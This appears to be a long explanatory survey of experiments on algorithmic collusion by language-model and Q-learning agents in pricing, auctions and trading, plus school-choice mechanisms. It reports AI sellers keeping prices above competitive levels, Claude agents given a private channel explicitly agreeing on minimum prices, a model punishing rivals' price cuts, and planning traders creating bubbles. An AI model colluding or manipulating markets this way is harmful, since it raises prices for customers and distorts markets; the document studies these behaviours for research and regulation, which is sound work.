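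The models often mentioned price wars in their notes. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset a market to an earlier point and replaced a seller's notes with notes from another run that included advice to avoid price wars. The seller then charged substantially more than it had with its own notes. This suggests that concern about price wars helps keep prices high, but it doesn't show that any seller would start one.

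The evidence for punishment was weaker. Under the first prompt, if the rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, a seller's price was about 1 cent lower in the next. Fish and colleagues considered this consistent with rewards and punishments. But Tran and Yu later found a similar pattern, about twice as strong, in a model that had no reason to punish a rival because they had told it to pursue only the current period's profit.

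### What the model sees and what its owner tells it

The same language model can set prices like a monopolist or like a competitor, depending on how its owner connects it to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested this in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), mainly in a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one makes every sale. Competition there should push prices almost down to cost.

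In one set-up, much like that of Fish and colleagues, each model set a price every period after reading both sellers' full price history. Prices stayed high, and customers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. In another set-up, each model decided only once every 25 periods. It read a summary of its own results, without its rival's prices, and chose probabilities for different prices. A program used these probabilities to draw the prices for the next 25 periods. Customers kept 95% of the gains.

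Bichler and colleagues tested which difference mattered by starting with a market like the one GPT-4 had played in and changing one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the original set-up scored about 1. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price changed almost nothing. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Making all the changes together, with a decision every 50 periods, lowered it to 0.13.

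Hiding prices from only one seller may achieve less. In a single run in the market with identical goods, a seller that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and followed its rival in raising prices. The price averaged 0.26 near the end of the run, whereas competition would have brought it to about 0.13 or less.

Instructions can have even larger effects. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two GPT-5-mini sellers told to value future profits settled at an average price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, without explaining how, they settled at 1.04, just above their unit cost of 1.00, which would earn them about a tenth of the competitive profit. A firm would have little reason to add this instruction voluntarily, and Keppo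 and colleagues note that a regulator might be unable to check whether it had done so.

Firms are more likely to rewrite their prompts to raise profits. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) automated this for two GPT-5.2 sellers that shared a prompt. In each of three cycles, the sellers played in four markets of 30 periods each, and then another model read the records and revised the prompt. That model could offer general strategies but not specific prices.

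The final prompt told sellers to think about their price relative to the rival's, keep a steady discount below the most expensive seller, avoid ties and stop experimenting after a couple of poor results. Prices became steadier and profits more evenly balanced, including in four markets the reviser had not seen. But the sellers had already been charging more than the competitive price, and their total profit did not change significantly. The design also resembles two competitors hiring the same consultant and letting the consultant read both firms' books, so it doesn't show what would happen if each firm improved its own prompt separately.

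If sellers can talk to each other, they don't need to signal through prices. Anthropic had three to eight Claude agents resell goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, and told each agent to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is an ordinary cartel rather than tacit collusion, and proposing it took no unusual skill.

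Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. But sellers with identical goods and costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition, so the match alone is weak evidence of collusion.

### Sellers that differ

In most of these experiments, every seller runs the same model with the same instructions. Real competitors will often use different software, and they may want different things from it. Keppo and colleagues tested several such differences with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that reasons before it answers. Patient sellers had instructions to value next period's profit at 95% of today's, and short-sighted ones to ignore the future. Each row gives the result of ten runs:

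| Two sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Both patient, one a smaller version of the model | 1.78 | 21% |

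In theory, a seller is more tempted to cheat when its rival is less likely to notice. In the petrol station example, if the rival notices only half of all price cuts, the minimum discount factor for collusion rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other seller first tried a higher price, got no reaction and settled at 1.55.

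Keppo and colleagues also tested larger groups of patient sellers. Three sellers charged 2.00 on average, four charged 1.63, and the cheapest of five ended at 1.51. The researchers report these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above a competitive price of 1.47, but that is the competitive price for two sellers. It falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, which puts the prices about 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. Adding sellers lowered prices, but five sellers were still not close to competing fully.

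In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies in markets with four sellers. Lee used the cheapest model from each company (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows how much of the extra profit from a monopoly the sellers captured, averaged over 20 runs. Two sellers used the row's model and two used the column's, so all four used the same model where the row and column match.

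| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72% | 92% | 73% | 35% |
| **Claude** | | 79% | 33% | −4% |
| **DeepSeek** | | | 24% | −11% |
| **GPT** | | | | −15% |

The figure was 2% with one seller of each kind. A low figure doesn't always mean low prices. Markets with only GPT sellers had an average price of 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that the sellers lost more from having fewer customers than they gained from charging more.

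Much of this pattern seems to come from the prices the models start at and when they stop adjusting them. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in every run and Claude at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and hardly changed afterward. But in 4 of the 20 Gemini-only markets, the price froze at its starting value of 3.00. Sellers in those markets each earned less than half the competitive profit, yet they described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

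The sellers in Lee's markets don't appear to have kept prices high by enforcing a cartel. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut Gemini, it lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude did so only 18% of the time. This made it profitable to price just below them. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the extra profit available to them, while the Gemini sellers, whose high opening price had made this possible, captured 59%.

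### Does mixing models bring prices down?

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. Lee finds that mixing models has no reliable effect on average. Mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit and single-model markets 40%, but chance could easily explain the gap. Under Lee's main method, no single mixture had a significant effect after correcting for the seven tested, though on a second test the market with all four models was significantly less collusive.

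Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Keppo and colleagues compare a pair of one patient and one short-sighted seller with a pair of patient sellers, which collude more than two short-sighted ones. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the markets it combines. By Lee's standard, differences in patience have little effect in the DeepSeek experiment, where the mixed pair charged 1.62 and the two matching pairs averaged 1.64. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, the mixed pair charged 2.00, above the average of 1.68. Applying Keppo and colleagues' stricter comparison to Lee's markets also gives inconsistent results. Replacing two Claude sellers with DeepSeek cut the sellers' gain from 79% to 33%, but the same change in a Gemini market left the gain unchanged.

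The studies also varied the sellers in different ways. A seller told to ignore the future has a reason to undercut, whereas one that merely runs another company's model does not. Lee gave every seller the same goal and the same information. Keppo and colleagues came closest to this when they paired a larger model with a smaller one. The price barely changed, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. Keppo and colleagues' result on data may partly reflect how little the sellers knew in total, since the study did not test a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices. Bichler and colleagues did test such a pair, and prices fell even though the sellers did not differ.

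Lee's markets also had four sellers instead of two, and the models did almost no reasoning. Both differences could matter. A regulator therefore can't rely on a variety of suppliers to keep prices competitive. It would need to know which models are in the market and what their owners have asked them to do.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

High prices can persist because sellers would punish a price cut or because nobody tries one. To tell these apart, Tran and Yu audited language models the same way as Q-learners. They copied a running market, forced a price cut in the copy, and compared it with the original. The copy included the notes the models had written to themselves, and both markets continued with the same random draws. The cut was usually 10% and lasted one period.

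Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and in the copy the auditor forces one down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. A rival maximising its current profit would match only about a third of the cut. The response counts as enforcement only if the rival matches more than that and the cut does not raise the profit of the seller that was forced to make it.

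Tran and Yu checked the method on sellers whose behaviour they already knew. An open model told to punish price cuts lowered its price by 1.72 times the original cut, and the original cut lost money. Sellers told to consider only the current period had no motive to punish, so their responses served as a comparison. Tran and Yu also multiplied all costs and prices by ten. This only changes the units, like switching from dollars to dimes, so a seller that understands its market should multiply its price by ten too, but many models did not. One had learned to charge half a unit more than cost, which was close to the competitive price when cost was 1. When cost was 10, it charged about 10.50, although the competitive price had risen to 14.70.

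### Two pairs with the same profits

Tran and Yu used the audit to study what sellers learn from training. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to higher profit more likely in future. Some copies trained against a copycat seller that always charged the model's price from the previous period. Others trained against a cheat that undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% about half the time. After training, each model played against a copy of itself.

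| | Trained against the copycat | Trained against the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Price | about 2.00 | about 2.00 |
| Profit, competitive level = 1 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Rival's response to a 10% cut | none | matches it in full |
| Change in profit from the cut | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The right-hand column comes from one training run, and the last row is in units of one period's competitive profit. Nobody could tell the two pairs apart by looking at their prices or profits. A statistical study of past prices wouldn't help either, because neither pair's prices change enough to show how a seller would react.

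When both sellers charge 2.00, each earns about 0.33 a period. If one seller cuts its price to 1.80 for a single period and the other doesn't react, the seller that cut earns about 0.42. The gain of 0.09 is 39% of the competitive profit of 0.22, which is the figure in the table. If the rival matches the cut one period late, it charges 1.80 just as the first seller returns to 2.00. The first seller then earns only about 0.24 in that period, which cancels the gain.

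The models behave differently because they trained against different opponents. The copycat never cut its price first, so the model trained against it learned that its own cuts backfire but never had to respond to a rival's. Tran and Yu describe this model as deterred. When two such models compete, neither cuts its price, although either could do so without being punished. The model trained against the cheat faced constant price cuts and learned to match them because matching was profitable in the next period. Enforcement was a by-product of this training and appeared only when the model faced a copy of itself, as might happen if two competing firms bought the same model.

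Even this enforcement was weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and only narrowly in two of those. In three others, the sellers kept prices high, but after a forced cut they only passed the lower price back and forth, so the cut stayed profitable. In the last two, they undercut each other into a price war. Small cuts were profitable even in pairs that matched them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both sellers earn more when prices fall slightly.

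A price war would have been a better response to the cheat, because it would have stopped it from undercutting for ten periods and earned the model more overall. No language model discovered this tactic without help, because each tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn from. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in a tenth of the model's answers during training, the model learned the tactic in all four runs, but in three of them it used the tactic mostly in situations similar to the forced ones. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered it in 49 of 50 runs, with about 30 times as much experience.

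When the model trained only against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup that kept its price close to the competitive level, and it did not respond to its rival. In that training, a seller's best price did not depend on what its rival had just done.

### The one model that retaliated

Most firms would use a language model without training it further. Among the prompted models that Tran and Yu audited as price-setters, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. In a version of Fish and colleagues' set-up, with reasoning effort on high, it matched a 10% cut in full. It didn't when told to consider only the current period, so the response seems to depend on taking future profit into account. Its gains and losses from forced price cuts varied too much to show whether cheating was profitable.

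GPT-5.2 still reached cartel-like prices in only two of its eight markets. Of the other six, one settled above the monopoly price, one had a lasting gap between the two sellers, two settled at low prices, and two still had falling prices after 100 periods. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, which could be due to chance.

Fish and colleagues, in a revision from August 2026, report that their results hold with the same model at the same reasoning effort. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Fish and colleagues test whether prices and profits exceed the competitive level, while Tran and Yu test whether sellers achieve what a cartel would. The average price in Tran and Yu's eight markets was above the monopoly level, and therefore above the competitive level too. Tran and Yu also stopped GPT-5.2's markets earlier than the 300 periods of the original experiment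 and used only one of its two prompts.

Models' replies are a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its replies and did retaliate, while open models mentioned them in up to 16% of replies but never retaliated. This fits the experiment in which Fish and colleagues swapped sellers' notes. A seller may keep its price high because it fears a punishment its rival would never carry out.

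Tran and Yu warn against reading their results as proof that language models can't collude. The price cuts they forced lasted only one period, so a seller that punishes only repeated cheating would look harmless. They trained only small models, and with nine training runs, the true share of runs that produce enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. They did not test other companies' most advanced models, or agents with tools. The audit also needs a market that someone can copy, so a regulator would have to rebuild a firm's pricing system in a simulation or compare similar markets.

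### Do abler models collude more?

A model needs no strategic ability to overcharge. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. Raising prices in a way that increases profit is harder, and the evidence is mixed on whether stronger models do it better.

GPT-5-mini is the more capable of the two main models that Keppo and colleagues used. A pair of GPT-5-mini sellers charged 57% above the competitive price, compared with 22% for a DeepSeek pair. The higher price hurt customers more but would be less profitable. Each GPT-5-mini seller would earn about 0.24 a period at a price of 2.31, barely more than the competitive 0.22, while each DeepSeek seller would earn about 0.33 at 1.80, close to the monopoly profit. Lee's four models were all from the cheapest tier, yet their results ranged from almost none of the monopoly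 gain to most of it, so habits such as a fixed opening price may matter more than general ability.

The only evidence that ability matters for enforcement comes from GPT-5.2. It was among the strongest models in the audit, but a smaller model with equally high reasoning effort didn't punish. Tran and Yu also can't separate the model's effect from that of the memory files it used.

More reasoning may also make a seller quicker to undercut. Bichler and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in any of these experiments, in the market with identical goods. Two sellers without reasoning charged the highest permitted price in almost every period and shared the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price fell slightly and one seller took 96% of the profit. These were single runs, so they show only that this can happen.

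A more capable rival can profit by undercutting a seller that keeps its price high and doesn't respond to the cuts. Bichler and colleagues matched a language model with an algorithm that calculates after each period what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm stayed just below the model's high price and took 71% of their combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about half the permitted maximum. The same tactic would probably earn much less against a seller that matches every cut, as GPT-5.2 did.

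## What happens to auctions and trading when learning agents bid?

Competition can also fail among buyers. If all the bidders in an auction bid low, the seller earns less. Advertisers are especially likely to leave bidding to software because websites auction ad space whenever someone opens a page, and one advertiser may enter thousands of these auctions a day. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated such auctions with Q-learning bidders.

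In each simulation, two algorithms competed for an item that both valued at 1. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The winner paid its own bid in a first-price auction and the losing bid in a second-price auction. Unlike the pricing algorithms of Calvano and colleagues, these had no memory of past bids, so each kept only 19 estimates, one for each possible bid.

Two good strategists meeting once would both bid 0.95 in either a second-price or a first-price auction, or perhaps 0.90 in the first-price auction. In 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the algorithms ended up paying the seller an average of 0.95 per auction under the second-price rule and 0.24 under the first-price rule.

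### Why first-price bids stay low

Suppose algorithms A and B both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average.

1. A happens to try 0.35. It wins every auction and earns 0.65, so it keeps bidding 0.35.
2. B now wins nothing with 0.30. Its estimate for that bid falls, and it tries others.
3. If B jumps to 0.60, it wins, but it then finds that 0.40 also wins and costs less. B's bid comes back down to just above A's.
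4. Sooner or later both bid the same amount again, say 0.35. Each now earns 0.325 per auction, less than when both bid 0.30.
5. A's estimate for 0.35 sinks below its old estimate for 0.30, so it tries lower bids again. When both algorithms happen to do this together, they earn more and stay there for a while.

In a second-price auction, step 3 doesn't happen. If B jumps to 0.95, it still pays only A's bid, so it has no reason to lower its bid. A can win again only by matching B, and the bids end up at 0.95.

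Banchio and Skrzypacz found evidence against two other explanations. The first is that second-price auctions are easier to learn because one bid is best whatever the rival does. The algorithms still bid competitively when that property was removed by making the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids, mostly the losing one. The second is that second-price bidders never discover low bids. When both algorithms started at 0.40 and experimented enough, second-price bids still rose to the competitive level, while first-price bids stayed low. Programming the algorithms to favour lower bids when they experimented produced low bids under both rules, which fits the explanation above.

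Adding a third bidding algorithm made low bids harder to sustain in first-price auctions, but low bids returned when the algorithms gave more weight to future profits. A minimum price of 0.20 raised bids mainly by ruling out the lowest ones.

### Telling bidders the lowest winning bid

Google moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019 and began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A bidding algorithm can use that figure to calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. When Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated this with 19 possible bids, first-price bids rose to about 0.90.

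With the extra information, step 5 no longer happens. A returns to 0.30 only because its estimate for that bid dates from when B was also bidding 0.30. If A can check how every bid would have done after each auction, it learns that 0.30 would have lost to B's 0.35 and that 0.40 would have won for certain, so it raises its bid next.

This can be reconciled with the experiments in which hiding a rival's price made language-model sellers compete harder, because a bidder can use information about a rival in two ways. It can calculate what it would have earned from a different bid, or check whether the rival is keeping to a collusive arrangement. These algorithms had no memory, so they could do only the first. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders with memory might use the same information to collude, for example by taking turns to win.

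Taking turns is easier to sustain in a second-price auction than in a first-price one. When it is A's turn, A bids 0.95, B bids 0.05 and A pays 0.05. If B cheats, the best it can do is tie at 0.95, for a half chance of gaining 0.05. With so little to gain, B may keep to the arrangement even if it values a dollar of profit from the next auction at only 3 cents today. In a first-price auction, A has to bid low to pay a low price, so B can outbid it for little more, and the arrangement lasts only if B values that future dollar at about 63 cents or more. Hiding the bids would not prevent turn-taking, since the bidders only need to know who won. The second-price auction did well in these simulations partly because the algorithms were too simple to take turns.

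### Lying to one's own bidding agent

An advertiser usually tells a bidding program what an advertisement is worth and lets it bid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, showed that when the programs are no-regret learners, an advertiser can have a reason to give its program a false value. This is true even in repeated second-price auctions, although honesty is the best strategy in a single one.

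The main algorithm, multiplicative weights, starts by giving equal probability to every bid up to its user's stated value. After each auction, it shifts probability towards the bids that would have earned more. Suppose user 1 values the item at 1, user 2 at 0.5, and both tell their agents the truth. If the agents bid those values, user 1 would win and pay 0.5.

Agent 1 soon learns to bid above 0.5, because those bids always win. The rival's bid sets the price, so these bids all cost the same and agent 1 chooses evenly among them. Agent 2 then loses every auction, no matter what it bids. It gets no feedback favouring 0.5 over 0.1, so it keeps the mixture of bids it had reached early on, which covers the whole range from 0 to 0.5. In the simulation, user 1 paid only about 0.27 on average.

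Now suppose user 1 really values the item at 0.4. If she is honest, she always loses to user 2 and gains nothing. If she tells her agent that the item is worth 1, the agents behave as before, and she wins almost every auction even though user 2 values the item more. She pays about 0.27 and gains about 0.13 each time.

User 2 can't gain by claiming a value of 2 in response. That would reproduce the original example with every figure doubled, so he would pay about 0.54 for something worth 0.5 to him. But if he had exaggerated first, he would have shut out user 1 instead. Kolumbus and Nisan found many equilibria of this kind and no natural way to predict which one users would reach. A user who could visibly commit to an exaggerated value would have an advantage.

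In a first-price auction, users do best by telling their agents their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for a large class of no-regret learners that rarely choose bids with a poor record, provided the pattern of bids settles down. The agent with the higher value then nearly always wins and pays about the lower value. If user 1 claimed a value of 1 when hers was 0.4 and user 2's was 0.5, she would win, pay about 0.5 and lose money. Truthful reporting probably works because a first-price winner saves money by lowering its bid, which gives the other agent chances to win and so a reason to keep bidding seriously.

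Other no-regret learners can still keep first-price bids low. Suppose two agents with values of 1 repeat a cycle of four auctions, in which both bid 0, then 0.46, then 0.64, then 0.73. Each earns an average of about 0.271 per auction. No fixed bid would have earned more, since a bid just above 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 earns about 0.27 and a bid just above 0 earns 0.25. Neither agent has any regret, but the seller receives on average less than half the competitive price.

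Users can also gain by misreporting their values to their learning agents when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots, one of which gets half as many clicks as the other. With two users who have equal values, the seller would receive 33% of the total value in equilibrium, and received 31% when both users reported honestly to their agents. If one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates somewhat, the seller's share falls to 11%.

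### Which auction rules held up?

The two sets of experiments seem to favour opposite payment rules:

| Auction | Bidders' values | Seller's revenue | Competitive revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, Q-learners that know only their own result | 1 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.90–0.95 |
| First-price, Q-learners told the lowest winning bid | 1 and 1 | about 0.90 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Second-price, Q-learners | 1 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
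| First-price, multiplicative weights | 1 and 0.5 | about 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second-price, multiplicative weights | 1 and 0.5 | about 0.27 | 0.50 |

Differences in what the bidders can learn explain much of the conflict. Bidders using multiplicative weights evaluate every possible bid after each auction, and the Q-learners could do the same when told the lowest winning bid. First-price auctions for a single item held up in both cases. The second-price auction held up when the bidders had equal values, because a losing bidder could start winning again by bidding more. It failed when one bidder was certain to lose and had no reason to bid seriously.

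The Q-learning result may be fragile. Banchio and Skrzypacz set every starting estimate at 100, more than any bid could earn, so that the algorithms would try every bid. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low first-price bids depend on these high starting estimates. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the payment rule made almost no difference to revenue when the bidders were basic Q-learners. Second-price auctions earned more with a different family of learning algorithms, and first-price auctions earned more with programs that pace an advertiser's spending. So a seller who doesn't know what software the bidders use can't be sure which rule will earn more.

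More capable agents would solve part of the problem. GPT-5 bid its exact value in the second-price auctions described earlier. If agent 2 did the same, user 1 would have to pay 0.5 and her lie would no longer help. But an agent that will lose anyway gives up nothing by bidding zero. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that a bidder with the highest value can exploit this by making tiny payments to the other agents. For example, if agent 2 receives a cent whenever it bids zero, it will learn to bid zero, and user 1 will get the item for almost nothing.

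Language models may also coordinate their bids. Tran and Yu cite Agrawal and colleagues (2025) as evidence that they do so in auctions.

### How informed traders make money

A trader who knows that a share is underpriced wants to buy it without raising the price. The economist Albert Kyle described this problem in 1985 in what is now a standard model of financial markets. In the model, informed traders know what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and raises the price when buy orders exceed sell orders. The noise traders' orders partly hide the informed ones, but a large informed order still moves the price against the trader who placed it.

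Suppose two informed traders know that a share is worth $1 more than everyone else expects. In Tran and Yu's version of the model, each orders 0.71 units in the competitive equilibrium. The price rises by about 67 cents on average, and each trader earns about 24 cents. If they acted as a cartel, each would order only 0.53 units, the price would rise by 50 cents, and each would earn about 27 cents. But a trader who secretly ordered 0.80 while the other stayed at 0.53 would earn about 30 cents, so each is tempted to cheat. If neither cheats, the price reflects only half of the news instead of two-thirds, and everyone who relies on it is less well informed.

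### Punishment and over-caution

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used Q-learning algorithms as the informed traders in an extended version of this market that also included investors who trade on price alone. The algorithms did not communicate, yet they earned more than the competitive profit in a wide range of conditions, for two different reasons.

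When noise traders were not very active and prices were slow to reflect the asset's value, the algorithms learned a form of punishment. They traded gently as long as the price stayed near the level that gentle trading would produce. If the price moved too far from that level, they all traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profit. Noise makes it hard to tell whether anyone has cheated, as with the petrol station's lost sales. Dou and colleagues proved that even perfectly rational traders can't sustain collusion this way when noise is high.

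With a lot of noise, the algorithms still traded too little, because of an error in how they learned. Noise affects the profit on a large order more than on a small one. In the example above, a typical random price movement changes the profit by 33 cents on an order of 0.71 and by 25 cents on an order of 0.53. An algorithm that has bad luck with large orders may abandon them for good, while one that has good luck keeps placing them until the luck averages out. As a result, only mistakes that favour caution last, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

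In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", as Hartline does, but his reason is that the algorithms made no agreement. The price is still less informative, whatever the behavior is called.

The Q-learners had been trading 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but when Tran and Yu forced one to depart from this restrained trading, its rival did not react and the departure was profitable. With much less noise, the rival reacted, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

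An exchange can't reliably solve the problem by making trading more or less anonymous. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026) reports that the algorithms' profits were well above the competitive level when noise was low or high, but not in between. But better feedback helps with the learning error. Tran and Yu found that the error disappeared when the algorithms could also evaluate orders they had not placed, much as knowing the lowest winning bid helped first-price bidders.

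Better traders should also make fewer such errors. In Tran and Yu's market, GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. Dou and colleagues doubt that firms would upgrade their algorithms, because their rivals would do the same and everyone's profits would shrink. This is unconvincing, since the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up.

### Traders that plan ahead

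Greater ability can also make a market less stable. The Q-learners above only react to what has just happened. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) studies algorithms with an added planning module, which predicts how an action now will affect later opportunities. The market in the study also contains momentum traders, who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls.

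Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from $100 to $110. Informed traders who plan ahead can buy together and push the price past $110. Momentum traders then buy too, pushing it to, say, $120. The informed traders sell to them before the price falls back to $110. Bad news can produce the same pattern in reverse.

This is harder to coordinate than keeping a price high. Once the bubble is large, each informed trader wants to sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the other traders have little way to punish one who cheats. Dou reports that the planning algorithms nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using a combination of price triggers. When momentum trading was strong, they settled on strategies for creating bubbles and profiting from their collapse. According to Goldstein, the simpler Q-learners did not behave this way.

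Human speculators could do something similar in theory. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long and colleagues with showing that rational speculators can amplify momentum trading, and derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker. The simulations also show that software can find such a strategy by itself and carry it out with others.

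Nobody has shown that this happens in a real financial market. Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because algorithms don't react to being in a laboratory. But the results carry over only if the simulated algorithms and market resemble the real ones, and Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

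## Who loses when some participants are better strategists than others?

Most of these simulations gave every bidder or trader the same software. When abilities differ, an institution can work well on average and still treat weaker strategists badly. Boston's public schools had this problem long before AI agents existed. From 1999 to 2005, the city assigned more than 75,000 students by the Boston mechanism. Under this rule, schools admit students permanently in each round, starting with those who ranked them first, so a family that misses its first choice may find its second choice already full.

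Some families understood this. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) describes a group of about 180 parents who met regularly to discuss tactics. The group advised members to put a less popular school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. Other families took risks they may not have known about. Nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27% of them got no school on their list.

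### Losing a school place by being honest

Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. Ivy likes B best, then A, then C. Omar likes B best, then C, then A. Nora likes A best, then B, then C. School A gives priority to Omar, then Ivy, then Nora, while B gives it to Nora, then Omar, then Ivy. Ivy's and Omar's families understand the rule, and Nora's family reports her true ranking.

If all three rank honestly, Omar beats Ivy to B, Nora gets A and Ivy ends up at C. Ivy's family can predict this, so it ranks A first. Ivy has priority over Nora there and takes the place. Nora then tries B, where she has the highest priority, but Omar took that place in the first round. She ends up at C, her last choice.

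| | Ivy | Omar | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, everyone honest | C (3rd choice) | B (1st) | A (1st) |
| Boston, only Nora honest | A (2nd) | B (1st) | C (3rd) |
| Boston, everyone strategic | A (2nd) | C (2nd) | B (2nd) |
| Deferred acceptance | A (2nd) | C (2nd) | B (2nd) |

Nora would have got a place at B under deferred acceptance, but here she loses it to Omar because her family ranked the schools honestly. If her family had been strategic too, it would have ranked B first and she would have got in.

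Pathak and Sönmez proved that this holds in general. In equilibrium, an honest student goes behind every strategic student in the queue for any school except her first choice. Strategic students do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, provided they reach the equilibrium that is best for them. That condition matters little in practice, because in simulations with Boston's data the choice of equilibrium affected less than one student in about 3,000. Honest students can gain or lose. One may win a place at her first choice because another honest student with higher priority there ranked it second.

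When an honest family learns to strategise, it does at least as well as before, but families that were already strategic do no better and may do worse. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed replacing the mechanism, telling a public hearing in 2005, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources." The city adopted deferred acceptance that July, partly to protect parents who don't strategise well.

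The proofs assume that every school ranks all students in a strict order, but many schools break ties by lottery. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) showed that with lotteries, some students do better by being honest, as long as others know they will be honest. If everyone knows that Nora will rank A first whatever happens, some strategic families will avoid A, which improves her odds. The field studies reviewed in the paper have mixed results. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, honest and strategic families both did better under the Boston mechanism than they would have under deferred acceptance, though strategic families gained more. A study of one Beijing neighbourhood found that honest families gained more, and one in Amsterdam found that students were better off under deferred acceptance.

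Some strategic skill can also leave a participant worse off than none. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) tested a variant of deferred acceptance in which misreporting preferences can help, but the helpful misreports are hard to find. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test tried to exploit it and ended up at worse schools. An experiment cited in *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) found the opposite under rules that are easier to manipulate, where less able participants did worse. A strong AI agent would probably avoid the high scorers' mistake, which would widen its lead over people who try to strategise unaided.

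### Exploiting a learner

Nora loses partly because the other families can predict what she will do. Learning software can be predictable too. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who repeatedly auctions an item to a single buyer's bidding program. The program is a mean-based no-regret learner, a common type that almost always chooses whatever has earned the most in total so far. Multiplicative weights, the algorithm in Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions, is mean-based.

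Suppose the auction runs every day for 600 days. The item is worth $25 to the buyer on half the days, $50 on a quarter and $100 on a quarter, in random order. No fixed price would earn the seller more than $25 a day on average. But suppose the seller makes the program either stay out or bid $100 and find out the price afterwards. The price is zero for the first 300 days and $100 for the rest. The program keeps a separate record for each of the three values.

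- On $100 days, bidding never loses money, so the program always bids.
- On $50 days, it gains $50 each time in the first half and loses $50 each time in the second. Its total stays positive until the very end, so it keeps bidding.
- On $25 days, it gains $25 each time in the first half and then loses $75 each time. The total runs out after about 100 more days, and it stops.

The seller earns $100 a day for 100 days, then $100 on about half of the remaining 200 days. That comes to $20,000, or about $33 a day over the whole period. By offering more options and timing the price rises carefully, the seller can collect almost the full $50 a day that the item is worth to the buyer on average.

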